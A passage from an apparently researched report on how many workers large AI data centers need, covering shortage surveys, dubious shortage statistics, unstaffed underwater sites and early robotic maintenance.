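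Much of the staff at a smaller building covers positions that are filled around the clock. Keeping two facilities technicians, two guards and one hardware technician on duty at all hours takes about 24 full-time equivalents, nearly half of the 50 people in JLARC's typical building.

Installation also continues after a site opens, and Goldman and Rapp describe AI data centers as never really finished. Oracle began receiving racks for Abilene's first building in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the building was fully running by late September. That is about 690 racks in three months, or between seven and eight a day. Assuming each rack took 100 hours of labor to move, connect and test, the work would have kept about 150 people busy full time. The same crew could then have moved on to the next building.

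JLARC counts equipment installation as construction. Its estimate of 35,000 direct construction-phase jobs includes 7,000 IT-related workers who make and install equipment. Some of these 7,000 work in factories, but together they are nearly as many as the people who operate all of Virginia's data centers. A company that counts installers as site staff will therefore report many more workers than JLARC would for the same building.

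The table shows one possible breakdown of the workforce of a 369 MW facility in its first year. Only the repair figure comes from the earlier estimate. The others are assumptions about how much labor each activity could plausibly need.

| Work | Assumption | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Server repair | 0.13 FTE per MW | 48 |
| Power and cooling, shifts | 12 people at all hours | 58 |
| Power and cooling, planned maintenance | 40 people on weekdays | 46 |
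| Security | 12 guards at all hours | 58 |
| Logistics and spare parts | 20 people on weekdays | 23 |
| Managers, trainers and network staff | 30 people on weekdays | 35 |
| Installing 2,440 racks in one year | 100 hours per rack | 136 |
| Total | | 404 |

The total is 1.1 FTE per MW, about three-quarters of Microsoft's count. Installation is the largest item. If it took 200 hours per rack, it would require 271 FTE and bring the total close to 550. Microsoft may also have hired people early to train them for the second facility.

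Installation would take less labor after the first year. JLARC notes that owners typically replace computer equipment every five years. Replacing a fifth of the racks each year would take 27 FTE instead of 136. Total staffing would fall to about 296 FTE, or 0.8 per MW, with facilities work and security together making up more than half and repairs about a sixth. An owner who replaces chips every two or three years would need roughly twice as many installers.

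This makes it less likely that inflated forecasts explain the gap. Only Microsoft's forecast can be checked against a count, and it was too low. Oracle's ratio of about 1.2 workers per MW is below the ratio at Fairwater, though the Fairwater count was taken just after opening. Differences in who counts as staff could also explain many of the lower forecasts. If Google's 200 jobs in Kansas City are all for direct employees and contractors double the workforce, as in Virginia, the campus would have about 0.8 workers per MW.

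The same adjustment would raise the development corporation's forecast for Abilene from 400 workers to 800. JLARC's ratio of one worker per 5,000 square feet also gives 800 for the campus's 4 million square feet. Oracle's figure of 1,000 is only 25 percent higher, and the campus has a gas plant that JLARC's typical building lacks. A headcount at Abilene would be a much better test, now that all eight buildings are probably running.

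### How the ratio changes with size

Small data centers employ the most people per megawatt (MW) because even a small site needs a minimum crew. Rumage estimates that an average facility of 2 to 5 MW employs about 30 people, or 6 to 15 per MW, which is enough to fill six posts around the clock. Fairwater is an example of how the ratio may fall as a single site grows.

| Site | Power (MW) | Jobs | Jobs per MW |
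|---|---|---|---|
| Small facility | 2–5 | 30 | 6–15 |
| Fairwater, first facility | 369 | 550 | 1.5 |
| Fairwater, two facilities | 737 | 800 | 1.1 |
| Fairwater, full campus | 2,263 | 1,250–2,000 | 0.6–0.9 |

The second facility will have about as much power as the first, but Microsoft expects it to add only 250 jobs. That is 0.7 jobs per additional MW, less than half the first facility's ratio. Managers, trainers and warehouse staff can serve both, and some of the people who installed the first facility's chips can install the second's.

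The range for the full campus is less certain. Epoch AI projects nine more buildings by 2028, which would add 450 jobs at Microsoft's usual 50 people per building. That is consistent with the company's statement that the northern expansion would bring hundreds more. The high end comes from Microsoft's October 2025 forecast of 2,000 jobs for the completed development, which may have assumed a different design.

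Jobs per MW have fallen partly because newer racks use more power, so the ratio can fall even if each technician looks after no more equipment than before. Jobs per rack would measure hardware work better, but companies rarely publish how many racks they have.

Older figures for servers per technician are of little use for AI sites. In 2013 Delfina Eberly, Facebook's director of data center operations, said that each of her operations staff could manage at least 20,000 servers. At that rate, one person could look after all 12,500 servers in the reference cluster, while the cautious repair estimate of 20 FTE works out to about 625 servers per technician. Facebook's servers were simpler machines without eight GPUs each, and its software could usually work around a failed server until it was repaired. Eberly's figure also left out guards, electricians and other building staff.

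At 0.8 to 1.5 workers per MW, the reference cluster, with 150 MW of IT power, would employ 120 to 225 people. The number could be higher if the cluster stood alone, but as part of a larger campus it could share guards and managers and might add only about 100 jobs.

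## How severe the staff shortage is

The evidence suggests a moderate, long-running staff shortage at data centers that are already open and a more serious one in the trades that build new sites. About half of data center operators have trouble finding qualified people. The reference cluster's staff of 120 to 225 would be small in most industries, but owners are opening many large sites at once. Two widely quoted figures, a worldwide shortage of 2.4 million workers and 340,000 unfilled US jobs, greatly exaggerate the problem.

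### What operators report

In April and May 2026, Donnellan and colleagues asked data center owners and operators which staffing problems their organizations had. Of 607 respondents, 53 percent had difficulty finding qualified candidates for open jobs, up from 46 percent a year earlier. A seven-point rise in samples this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Twenty-eight percent of respondents had lost staff to competitors, and 10 percent had lost staff to employers outside the industry. A third had lost staff to one or both, the same share as in 2025.

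Hiring was just as hard four years earlier. *The people challenge* (Ascierto, Brown and colleagues, 2021) put the share with hiring difficulties at 50 percent for 2020. Mission Critical, Data Center Post and GIXtools report Uptime's results for the next four years.

| Year | Operators with difficulty finding qualified candidates |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 50% |
| 2021 | 47% |
| 2022 | 53% |
| 2023 | 58% |
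| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 46% |
| 2026 | 53% |

The skills in short supply have changed. Of 572 respondents in 2026, 38 percent reported a gap in electrical skills, up from 25 percent in 2023. The same share reported a gap in junior and mid-level operations staff. Gaps in operations management were reported by 35 percent, and gaps in mechanical work, which includes cooling, by 34 percent. Donnellan and colleagues link the electrical increase to the construction of very large sites, which need electricians to install, test and run gigawatts of new equipment.

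### Who leaves

Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing and Hiring Survey Findings* (2025) covers 470 owners and operators, and 64 percent of those who answered the question had lost at least one employee in the past year. When asked to name up to three roles with the highest turnover, 57 percent of respondents chose junior and mid-level operations staff, 30 percent operations managers, 29 percent electrical staff and 21 percent mechanical staff.

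Uptime's turnover figures are shares of respondents, not of workers who quit, and other publications have confused the two. Data Center Post reports a 26 percent "turnover rate" for electrical trades in 2024, which probably comes from the same question in the previous year's survey. CFO Dive reports that competitors hire away 25 percent of data center personnel, but in Uptime's 2025 survey, 25 percent was the share of organizations that had lost anyone to a competitor.

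Enterprises, which run data centers for their own use, tend to lose longer-serving employees than colocation companies do. In Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025), 72 percent of enterprise respondents said that employees who left had typically stayed at least three years, compared with 51 percent at colocation companies. Weinschenk (2025), in *Survey highlights industry staffing crisis*, suggests that many of the longest-serving employees who leave are retiring. A site can train a junior technician in months, but a departing veteran may be the only person who knows how its older equipment behaves.

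About two-thirds of 253 respondents said that staff shortages in their customers' data centers had caused delays or disruptions, though only 6 percent called them major. These answers reflect the experience of suppliers, who might have to postpone an installation, for example, because the customer has nobody free to supervise it. They don't show how often operators' own sites were short-handed.

### Limits of the surveys

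Respondents to Uptime's survey choose to take part, and companies with hiring problems may be more willing to answer questions about staffing. The survey sets no threshold for "difficulty", so a company that spent three months looking for one electrician gives the same answer as one with hundreds of empty posts. The percentages therefore show how common hiring problems are, but not how many jobs are vacant.

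Because 76 percent of respondents have no dense racks, the survey could understate or overstate the shortage at AI sites. The shortage could be worse there because AI sites need people who understand liquid cooling, and few technicians have worked with it. But the companies that own the largest AI sites can usually pay more than a bank or a hospital with a small server room, which could make hiring easier.

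The surveys are better at showing trends, provided that similar companies answer each year. The electrical gap has grown by 13 points in three years, far more than chance would explain. Job advertisements show a similar increase. In Deloitte's analysis of US advertisements, data center postings for electrical technicians rose by more than 180 percent from 2023 to 2025.

### How long jobs stay open

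*US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, 2026) reports that employers advertise half of their technician jobs for more than a month. This figure means little without a comparison to other skilled jobs, because interviews and background checks take weeks in many industries. If half of the jobs are still open after 30 days and employers fill the same share of open jobs each day, the average vacancy lasts about 43 days.

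Other estimates of hiring time are longer. Area Development's *Five Strategies to Tackle the Data Center Talent Shortage* (2024) says jobs often take at least two months to fill and only about 15 percent of applicants meet the minimum requirements. Introl's *340,000 Empty Desks* gives three months for facilities technicians and 4.2 months for engineers who design and oversee electrical and mechanical systems. Introl supplies field engineers to data centers, so it benefits if customers expect hiring to be difficult.

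Even the longer hiring times would leave an established site only slightly short of staff. Suppose a site with 200 workers has to replace a fifth of them, or 40, each year. If each job stays empty for 43 days, about five are vacant at any time, or 2.4 percent. If each stays empty for three months, about ten are vacant, or 5 percent. Training would add to the gap, because a new technician can't immediately work alone. But a new site has to fill all 200 jobs before it can run normally, so the same delays could push back its opening.

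Demand for data center workers is growing. In July 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US job advertisements containing the words "data center" had more than doubled in two years, while total job advertisements fell by about 12 percent. The ten largest technology companies posted 71 percent of the data center advertisements in 2026. Some of the advertisements counted were for unrelated jobs. Cleared4Takeoff's *Data Centers and Workforce Readiness* cites a narrower count by the labor-data company Lightcast, which found 27,650 postings worldwide for data center technicians and engineers in the six months to February 2026, up 23 percent from the previous six months.

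Interest among job seekers has grown even faster. A later Indeed Hiring Lab analysis shows that searches for data center work doubled between 2024 and late 2025, then doubled again in about six months. A quarter of these searches included the word "technician." Many of the job seekers won't be qualified, but employers who are willing to train beginners have more candidates than they did two years ago.

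### What pay shows

When employers can't find enough workers, they usually have to offer more money. Indeed found that data center job ads with hourly pay offer installation and maintenance workers 42 percent, or $10 an hour, more than similar ads elsewhere. That implies about $34 an hour instead of $24, or roughly $70,000 for a 2,080-hour year. Fortune (2026) gives a similar figure for data center technicians, a median of $71,000.

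The pay premium probably overstates the shortage, because data center jobs may involve more night shifts or more demanding work than other jobs in the same category. In advertisements that state yearly pay, the premium is only 12 percent.

In Uptime's 2025 staffing survey, 55 percent of respondents had increased total salary spending over the past year, 37 percent reported no change and 8 percent had reduced it. Some of the increases must come from larger staffs and ordinary raises. If qualified workers were extremely scarce everywhere, fewer employers could have held spending steady.

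### The retirement wave

Almost a quarter of data center staff could retire in the next decade (Cawley, 2026). This is close to the normal rate for a workforce with an even spread of ages. If careers last 40 years, a quarter of workers retire every ten years. The industry would need to hire about 2.5 percent of its staff each year to replace retirees.

Equinix's *Why Career Opportunities Abound in the Data Center Industry* (2022) cited an Uptime survey as suggesting that half of the world's data center engineering staff would retire by 2025. But the share of operators reporting difficulty hiring fell from 58 percent in 2023 to 46 percent in 2025, when retirements on that scale should have made hiring much harder.

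Ascierto and colleagues were more cautious in 2021, expecting retirements to be spread over many years and concentrated in North America and Western Europe. They inferred that the workforce was older than average because 45 percent of respondents to Uptime's 2019 survey had at least 20 years of experience in data centers. But many respondents to Uptime's surveys are managers and executives, so their experience is a poor guide to the age of technicians. A better indicator is that in 2025 about 40 percent of respondents estimated that no more than a tenth of their data center employees were under 30. Retirement is therefore likely to reduce experience steadily, and to be a worse problem at older sites with few young staff.

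### Where the 2.4 million figure came from

In March 2026, Equinix executives Abdel and Morandi wrote in *The Heartbeat of the Digital World Runs on People* that Uptime estimated a current shortage of about 2.4 million workers. That figure likely comes from a 2021 forecast by Ascierto and colleagues that the industry's total staffing needs would grow from about 2.0 million full-time equivalents in 2019 to nearly 2.3 million in 2025. Most of those jobs were already filled, so the total doesn't measure a shortage.

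The forecast put additional jobs at about 325,000 worldwide over six years, including 84,200 in North America. Even these were new positions, not vacancies. Ascierto and colleagues expected growth of 3 percent a year by 2025. One more year at that rate would raise the total from 2.3 million to almost 2.4 million, which may explain the newer number. Equinix itself had correctly described the forecast in 2022 as the total number of staff needed.

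The forecast is also a poor guide to AI sites. Ascierto and colleagues assumed racks that draw 6 to 8 kilowatts in practice, and they left out liquid-cooled high-performance computing because they thought it would hardly affect the total. The forecast covers people who design and build data centers as well as those who operate them, and it counts the staff that well-run sites should have, which may be more than they employ.

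### Where the 340,000 figure came from

*The unprecedented growth of AI infrastructure*, by Salute, which sells staffing and training services, puts the current US shortage at 340,000 data center technicians and attributes the estimate to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Introl gives the same number as a forecast of unfilled jobs in construction and operations combined by the end of 2026. One of Introl's footnotes cites the BLS's employment projections directly, and another cites the BLS as quoted by Birm Group, a recruitment firm.

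The BLS is an unlikely source because it projects how many jobs and openings an industry will have, not how many openings will go unfilled. GIXtools cites a real, much smaller BLS projection that the industry would add 95,400 jobs by 2033.

The 340,000 figure also conflicts with employment data. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) counts 501,000 workers in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016. A shortage of 340,000 technicians would equal about two-thirds of that workforce, which includes many people in hosting and data-processing companies who never repair a server. Introl says 340,000 of 650,000 positions will be unfilled. If the 650,000 positions are all data center jobs, only 310,000 people would be working in 2026, far fewer than in 2023.

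The 340,000 figure may have started as a misreading of Uptime's 2021 forecast. In July 2025, Murrey wrote in *Building the Backbone* that more than 300,000 roles were unfilled and that the industry would need 2.3 million jobs. Both numbers closely match the forecast, but there the roughly 300,000 was expected growth, not unfilled roles. The change from 300,000 to 340,000 is harder to explain.

Dennis Cronin, a longtime figure in the industry, uses open roles to estimate an even larger shortage of 467,000 to 498,000 workers in core operating jobs, according to Data Center Frontier's *7x24 Exchange's Dennis Cronin on the Data Center Workforce Crisis*. If that refers to the US, there would be almost as many vacancies as there were workers in 2023. Counts of open roles can be too high because employers advertise the same job on several sites and keep some ads up permanently.

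| Figure | How others quote it | What it most likely measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 million | Current worldwide shortage | Total staff needed, including designers and builders |
| 340,000 | Missing US technicians | An unsupported forecast that combines construction and operations |
| 81,000 a year | Unfilled US electrician jobs | Openings in all industries, including replacements for people who leave |

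The electrician figure does come from the BLS. Introl calls these positions unfilled, but the BLS counts an opening even if an employer fills it the next day.

### The shortage of builders

Evidence of a shortage is stronger in construction. A contractors' association estimates that the US construction industry needs 349,000 new workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027 across every kind of building (Ma, 2026). *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, by the Washington policy research organization CSIS, models the AI build-out alone and finds that it could require about 140,000 additional skilled-trades workers by 2030 in a high-growth scenario.

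Contractors also report delays more directly than data center operators do. Chmura, an economics consultancy, cites a survey in which 92 percent of construction firms that were hiring had trouble finding qualified workers. According to Introl, in the past year a lack of workers delayed at least one project for 45 percent of contractors. Construction Owners cites data from the hiring platform Skillit showing that pay averages $81,800 on data center projects, 32 percent more than the $62,000 average on other projects.

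The effects are worst where many sites are under construction at once. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) reports that the boom is straining local suppliers and raising costs in Virginia and Texas. A shortage of electricians can also affect data centers that are already open, because electricians could work for either a builder or an operator's maintenance crew.

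Data centers may open late because they are waiting for equipment such as transformers, as well as for workers such as electricians. When Uptime asked 318 respondents in 2025 for their greatest challenges, 42 percent chose waiting times for equipment, 40 percent chose lowering costs and 37 percent chose hiring.

### Whether running clusters are short-handed

No one has published a count of vacant jobs at large AI clusters. Indirect evidence suggests that staff shortages have delayed new sites more than they have disrupted running ones. Weinschenk concluded in December 2025 that operators had kept their data centers running despite staffing problems, though "execution is not flawless." The share of operators reporting a recent outage has also kept falling, although better equipment could be offsetting the effects of smaller crews.

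Staffing at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin passed the company's year-end forecast six months early, which suggests that a large, well-funded company can still recruit. Smaller companies may be worse off. CBS News' *Data center demand is booming* quotes an operator who says that the supply of round-the-clock technical support keeps shrinking and that this threatens his ability to keep customers.

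Longer shifts could be a sign of a staff shortage. In Uptime's 2025 survey, about 20 percent of respondents reported typical shifts of more than ten hours, up from 16 percent a year earlier. But the increase is small enough to be chance, and many sites choose 12-hour shifts because they suit the rota.

A moderate shortage of hardware technicians would have a limited effect on a training cluster. On the cautious estimate, the reference cluster needs about 43 hands-on server repairs a day. If a tenth of the technician positions were vacant and nobody worked overtime, about four servers a day would go unrepaired. After a month, about 130 servers, or 1 percent of the cluster, would be awaiting repair. The remaining technicians could prevent this backlog by working about 11 percent more hours.

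Vacancies matter more in small teams that have to cover every hour of the day. A nine-person facilities team that keeps two people on duty exceeds Van Loo's overtime limit as soon as one member leaves. A shortage of a few qualified electricians could therefore be more dangerous than a larger shortage of people who swap server parts.

### What operators have done about it

Employers have raised pay, hired from competitors and lowered their entry requirements. Hiring from competitors moves workers from one company to another without adding any to the industry. Digital Realty hires master electricians, heating and cooling technicians, and people with no technology background, then trains them as data center engineers (Wagner, 2026, *Data center labor shortage pushes operators to train, poach and automate*). Some operators also hope automation will reduce the number of people they need.

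Abdel and Morandi describe Equinix's apprenticeships, its courses in Dallas, Paris and Singapore for people changing careers, and a program that introduces students aged 14 to 18 to the industry. Nearly 2,000 students took part in the program's pilot, and Equinix is extending the program to 77 markets. The company's foundation and the nonprofit Generation formed a coalition to train technicians, starting in Brazil. Equinix says another partner, Per Scholas, is expanding free training for facilities work in five US markets.

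Salute aims to recruit 10,000 veterans, service members, reservists and military spouses. The equipment maker Siemens has promised to train 200,000 electricians and manufacturing specialists by 2030, according to Introl, but many of them will work in other industries. Both figures are targets, and companies have published little about how many graduates take data center jobs or stay in them. The program for teenagers can't supply many technicians for several years.

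Retention may matter as much as recruitment. An opinion article in DatacenterDynamics argues that companies could solve much of the shortage by hiring inexperienced people and training them, and says that technicians in network operations centers typically leave after six to 12 months. The share of colocation companies with formal mentoring programs rose from 49 to 56 percent between 2024 and 2025, while the share of enterprises with them fell from 57 to 45 percent. Weinschenk suggests that enterprises may have lost the experienced employees who would have done the mentoring.

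Employers also recruit from a fairly narrow range of places. In 2025, Uptime asked organizations where they had found the most new employees and allowed up to two answers. Universities were named by 50 percent, but trade schools by only 13 percent and military or veterans' groups by 9 percent, even though electrical work is one of the two largest skills gaps and few electricians train at a university.

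## Data centers that have run with few or no people on site

Microsoft left 855 servers on the seabed for just over two years, where nobody could reach them, and only six broke. In the first months of the 2020 pandemic, operators kept ordinary data centers running with smaller crews. Both results are encouraging, but neither comes from a site much like an AI cluster. A GPU server draws about 40 times as much power as one of Microsoft's underwater servers and needs repairs far more often.

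### Two years off Orkney

On June 1, 2018, a Microsoft research team lowered a steel cylinder the size of a shipping container into the sea off Scotland's Orkney Islands. According to Microsoft's *Project Natick*, the cylinder held 12 racks with 864 servers in dry nitrogen and drew 240 kilowatts. The team planned to run it for up to five years without maintenance but raised it after 25 months. Microsoft says a local marine firm helped with maintenance and monitoring. That work was presumably on the vessel and its cables, since nobody could open the cylinder on the seabed.

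The team ran a second group of servers in an ordinary data center for comparison. Both groups had the same components, according to AIwire (2020). The failure counts come from DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*.

| Group | Servers | Failed | Share that failed | Failures per 1,000 servers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed | 855 | 6 | 0.7% | 3.3 |
| Land | 135 | 8 | 5.9% | 28 |

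The seabed servers failed about an eighth as often as servers on land. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 14 failures in total, and the 95 percent range runs from about 2.6 to 29 times fewer failures. The published counts also differ slightly. Microsoft gives 864 servers, not 855, and TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep-sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* reports eight failures underwater, probably a mix-up with the eight on land.

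Microsoft suspects the main causes are that nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and that nobody was there to bump the parts. DCD adds the sea's steady temperature as a third possible cause. The trial can't separate their effects, because the two groups differed in all three ways. If nitrogen explains most of the difference, keeping people out of a hall full of ordinary air would achieve little.

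The team took failed servers offline and left them in place unrepaired, with the idea that an owner would replace all the servers about every five years. At the seabed failure rate, less than 2 percent of the servers would fail within five years, compared with about 14 percent at the land rate. Raising the vessel to repair a single server would have made no sense, since it took a full day, a special barge and unusually calm seas.

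Natick also had much less power and cooling equipment to maintain than a large site on land. It used seawater instead of chillers and drew its electricity from the Orkney grid, which team member Spencer Fowers said most data center operators would consider unreliable. The trial therefore provides a lot of evidence about running servers unattended, but very little about generators and chillers.

Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, the head of its data center operations, told DCD that the project had worked but that she wasn't building underwater data centers anywhere.

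### China's underwater sites

The Chinese company Highlander built a commercial underwater data center off the island of Hainan. The first module went into the sea in March 2023, according to China Daily's *Underwater data center in good condition*. Each module has 24 racks and holds up to 500 servers, according to MERICS's *China commercializing energy-efficient underwater data centers*.

In June 2025, Su Yang, the general manager of Hicloud, the company behind the Hainan site, claimed that it had had zero server failures and needed no on-site maintenance (Xinhua, *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai*, 2025). At Natick's failure rate, a full module of 500 servers would have lost three or four by then, and the chance of losing none would be about 3 percent. The module may have been partly empty, or Su may have meant failures that customers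 noticed. He was also announcing a 1.6-billion-yuan project based on the same technology, so he had a reason to present Hainan well.

One Hainan module is more like an AI cluster than anything in Natick was. China Daily (2025) describes a vessel with more than 400 high-performance servers, which joined the site in February 2025 and runs an assistant based on the Chinese model DeepSeek. It had been in use for only about three and a half months when Su spoke. If its servers had needed hands-on repair as often as those of SAKURAONE, the Japanese cluster of 800 GPUs, between 13 and 50 would have broken by then. Either these servers are much simpler than SAKURAONE's, the sealed vessel greatly reduces failures, or the "zero failures" claim is incomplete.

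The underwater data center at Hainan is staffed from shore. *数据为啥放在海底* (Zhao and Cao, 2023) reports that the shore station has fewer than ten staff, which is enough to keep one person, and perhaps two, on duty at all hours. They can reach the power distribution, networking and monitoring equipment, which is in the station, but not the servers.

People can enter the company's newer site, which is ten kilometers off Shanghai. Its design includes an elevator that takes maintenance crews down to the servers, according to ScienceAlert's *China's New Underwater Data Centers Could Slash Power by Up to 90%* (2025). Putting the power equipment on a platform above the water greatly reduces maintenance costs, according to Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026). The site began operating in February 2026 with 2.3 MW of a planned 24 MW and has a control center on shore,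 according to Zhang's *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (2026).

Repairing a server in a sealed underwater capsule is expensive. W.Media's *Beneath the waves* (2025) explains that a barge with a crane has to lift out the whole capsule. One company reported that its first site needed no maintenance, but it still chose to pay for an elevator at its second.

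### "Lights-out" sites on land

A "lights-out" data center normally has nobody inside, though people may still visit. Phone companies have run small equipment huts and mobile-phone masts this way for decades, sending a technician when an alarm goes off.

Larger buildings that people describe as unstaffed often have someone there. At the site Van Loo described, where guards covered for part-time technicians, the longest gap between technicians' visits would have been four or five days. Equinix also does remote-hands work at its sites that lack round-the-clock staff. These arrangements show that a well-equipped building can usually get through a weekend without a technician, but they don't show what would happen after a month.

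### Smaller crews in the pandemic

The pandemic reduced data center crews in 2020 but never kept them away completely. Uptime Institute's *COVID-19 Update Bulletin No. 1* (2020) reported that US lockdown exemptions covered most key engineering and operations roles, and that the UK had classed data center staff as critical workers. A British trade association was still lobbying for cleaning and maintenance contractors to get the same status, even though many sites relied on outside crews for major maintenance.

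Operators rearranged projects and maintenance to suit the smaller crews, according to Uptime Institute's *Post-pandemic data centers* (2023). Mission Critical's *Minimizing critical facility risk during COVID-19 pandemic* advised them to decide in advance which jobs a skeleton crew could leave until last or drop, and to get permission early for maintenance visits that couldn't wait. Some operators prepared for staff to live on site. In Mission Critical's *Minimizing critical facility risk during COVID-19 pandemic, part 2*, a reader suggested stocking more than 40 days of canned food and having a way to purify water.

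In May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 451 Research (2020) reviewed the earnings reports of seven large US data center companies with about 8,500 MW of IT capacity at hundreds of sites. None reported any disruption to facility operations. Uptime similarly concluded in DCD's *Covid-19* that operators had mostly managed with reduced staff and deferred maintenance, and that few serious outages were directly related to the pandemic.

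This evidence is broad but shallow. Companies mention an outage in an earnings report only if it is large enough to matter to investors. The 451 review covers roughly the first two months of restrictions, too short a time for most postponed maintenance to cause trouble. Neither source gives the number of people who stayed, so neither shows how many staff a site needs per megawatt.

Operators later spent more on resilience, partly to protect themselves against future staff shortages, according to Uptime Institute's *COVID's impact on digital infrastructure* (2023). They didn't conclude that they had been overstaffed. The pandemic also sped up the move to remote operation.

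### What can wait, and for how long

Normal maintenance intervals give a rough idea of what a reduced crew can postpone. Battery capacity tests and breaker cleaning are usually a year or more apart, so delaying them by two or three months changes little. But a crew that neglects the generators for three months skips about a dozen inspections and three test runs.

Skipped tests don't usually break anything. They allow a fault in standby equipment to go unnoticed until the day the site needs that equipment. If hidden faults appear at a steady rate, the average chance that a unit won't work is:

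chance = faults per month × months between tests ÷ 2

Suppose each of the reference site's 70 generators has a 1 percent chance per month of developing a fault that goes unnoticed until the generator is next run, either in a test or in a grid outage. With monthly tests, an average of 0.35 generators would be out of order without anyone knowing. If the crew tested them only every six months, the average would be about two, and just before a test it would be about four. A site with one or two spare generators could cope with the average under monthly testing, but perhaps not with four faulty generators.

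A few months without incident under a reduced crew are weak evidence that the site is safe, because risk builds up during that time and the resulting failures may occur after the full crew has returned.

During Microsoft's outage in Sydney in August 2023, standby equipment failed when a small crew needed it. A voltage dip stopped the five chillers running in the two affected halls, and only one of the two standby chillers started, according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney*. The cause may have had nothing to do with maintenance, but one of the main purposes of routine tests is to find standby machines that won't start.

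iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reports that the crew there followed the written emergency procedure, but it didn't work. Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) shows that monitoring first raised alerts about storage and databases nearly two hours after the voltage dip. Service took much longer to recover than the halls had taken to overheat, and DCD puts the outage at 46 hours.

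### Storms and war

A few people have had to run a data center for days after a hurricane. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, a handful of employees of the web-hosting company DirectNIC lived in its downtown office tower and kept the servers online with a diesel generator. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, floodwater knocked out the fuel pumps in the basement of 75 Broad Street. Employees and some customers of the hosting company Peer 1 carried diesel up 17 flights of stairs to keep a generator running.

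In both cases the staff put off almost all work except supplying fuel. That worked because the sites were small. With the grid down, the reference cluster's site would burn about 42 five-gallon buckets of diesel a minute. A large AI site in a flooded city would depend on fuel trucks getting through. Its owner would probably do better to shut the cluster down before the tanks ran dry, because a training run can resume later. Web hosts have less room to do this because their customers expect their sites to stay up.

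If people can't stay with the machines, operators can sometimes move the work instead. DCD's *Escape from Ukraine* (2022) describes how cloud technology was used to evacuate a data center's servers from wartime Kyiv in software. Caixin Global reports that in May 2026 China Telecom sent computing jobs from Shanghai to a site more than 4,000 km away in Xinjiang, which cut the Shanghai site's power load by 75 percent. Such transfers are still mostly experimental, and a shortage of high-end chips makes them harder. To move a frontier training run, the owner would need another cluster of similar size with enough spare capacity.

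### How far this carries over to an AI cluster

Natick is the best documented of these cases, so it makes the clearest comparison. The repair figures for the reference cluster are based on SAKURAONE's fault rate, which implies that 4 to 15 of the cluster's 12,500 servers need hands-on repair each day.

| | Natick | Reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 864 | 12,500 |
| Power | 0.24 MW | 150 MW |
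| Power per server | 0.3 kW | 12 kW |
| Power per rack | 20 kW | About 80 kW |
| Servers lost without repairs, per 1,000 a year | 3.3 | 120–440 |

Natick lost 0.7 percent of its servers in 25 months. Without repairs, the reference cluster would lose the same share in one to three weeks. Part of the difference is that a GPU server has many more parts that can fail. Some of the cluster's losses would also come from faults such as loose connectors, which a technician could fix in minutes by reseating a part but which would be permanent in a sealed vessel.

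Sealing AI servers in nitrogen might reduce failures, but perhaps not by a factor of eight. Nitrogen and the absence of people would reduce corrosion and jostling, which mostly affect connectors. That could matter, since reseating fixes many faults. However, about 30 percent of the interruptions to Meta's 32,000-GPU job came from faults in GPU memory or computation, and I see no obvious reason a different gas would prevent those.

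The servers on Natick also ran separate jobs. More than 18 groups at Microsoft used them, and they later worked on COVID-19 research for volunteer computing projects, which divide a large problem into many independent pieces. When one server failed, the others kept working. In a training run, one failure would have stopped them all until a spare took over, and a site with no staff would eventually run out of spares.

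Answering users' questions is closer to Natick's kind of work than training is. A company can run many copies of a model, each on one server or a few, and lose a copy without stopping the others. The cluster would lose capacity gradually as servers failed, and its owner could decide how much to lose before sending in a technician. The same cluster would need nearly all its machines working to continue a training run at full size.

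None of the cases tests dense liquid cooling without people. Natick's racks drew 20 kilowatts each. If all 198 racks that W.Media reports for the Shanghai project are in its first phase, they average about 12 kilowatts. An NVL72 rack draws more than five times as much as one of Natick's. Even if automatic controls handle a cooling emergency, someone eventually has to replace the pumps and filters. The pandemic evidence has the same gap because it comes from ordinary data centers, mostly with air cooling and spare equipment, and their facilities crews kept coming to work.

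An AI company could still copy Natick's approach to repairs by installing extra servers at the start, leaving broken ones in place and replacing them all at once. At SAKURAONE's failure rate, it would need roughly 12 to 44 percent extra servers to go a year without repairs. If sealing the servers cut failures to an eighth of that rate, it would need 1.5 to 5.5 percent extra, which might be cheaper than employing repair technicians. Microsoft tested that eightfold improvement only once, on ordinary servers.

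## What robots can do in a data center

Instead of leaving broken servers in place, an owner could use robots to repair them. By late 2026, robots were moving racks and tracking inventory in working data centers, but those that handle cables and reseat parts were still in supervised trials. Published work from Meta and Microsoft covers separate steps of a repair, but none of it shows a robot repairing a liquid-cooled AI server from start to finish.

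### The steps of a repair

*Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) adapts the levels of automation for self-driving cars to data centers. At Level 0, people do everything, and at Level 1, a technician operates a machine. At Level 2, a robot does one specialized task under supervision or remote control. At Level 3, robots complete whole tasks with little supervision, and at Level 4, they make every repair unsupervised. The team, at Microsoft Research, was working between Levels 2 and 3.

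Robots are further along at reaching the rack than at any other step. TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks* describes an early Meta trial of motorized carts for moving loaded racks that weigh up to 1,500 kg. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers, reports that machines now move racks and track inventory at several Meta sites. The inventory robots still have trouble with corners and cables, and they lose time recharging. Workers have to move some of the machines between buildings.

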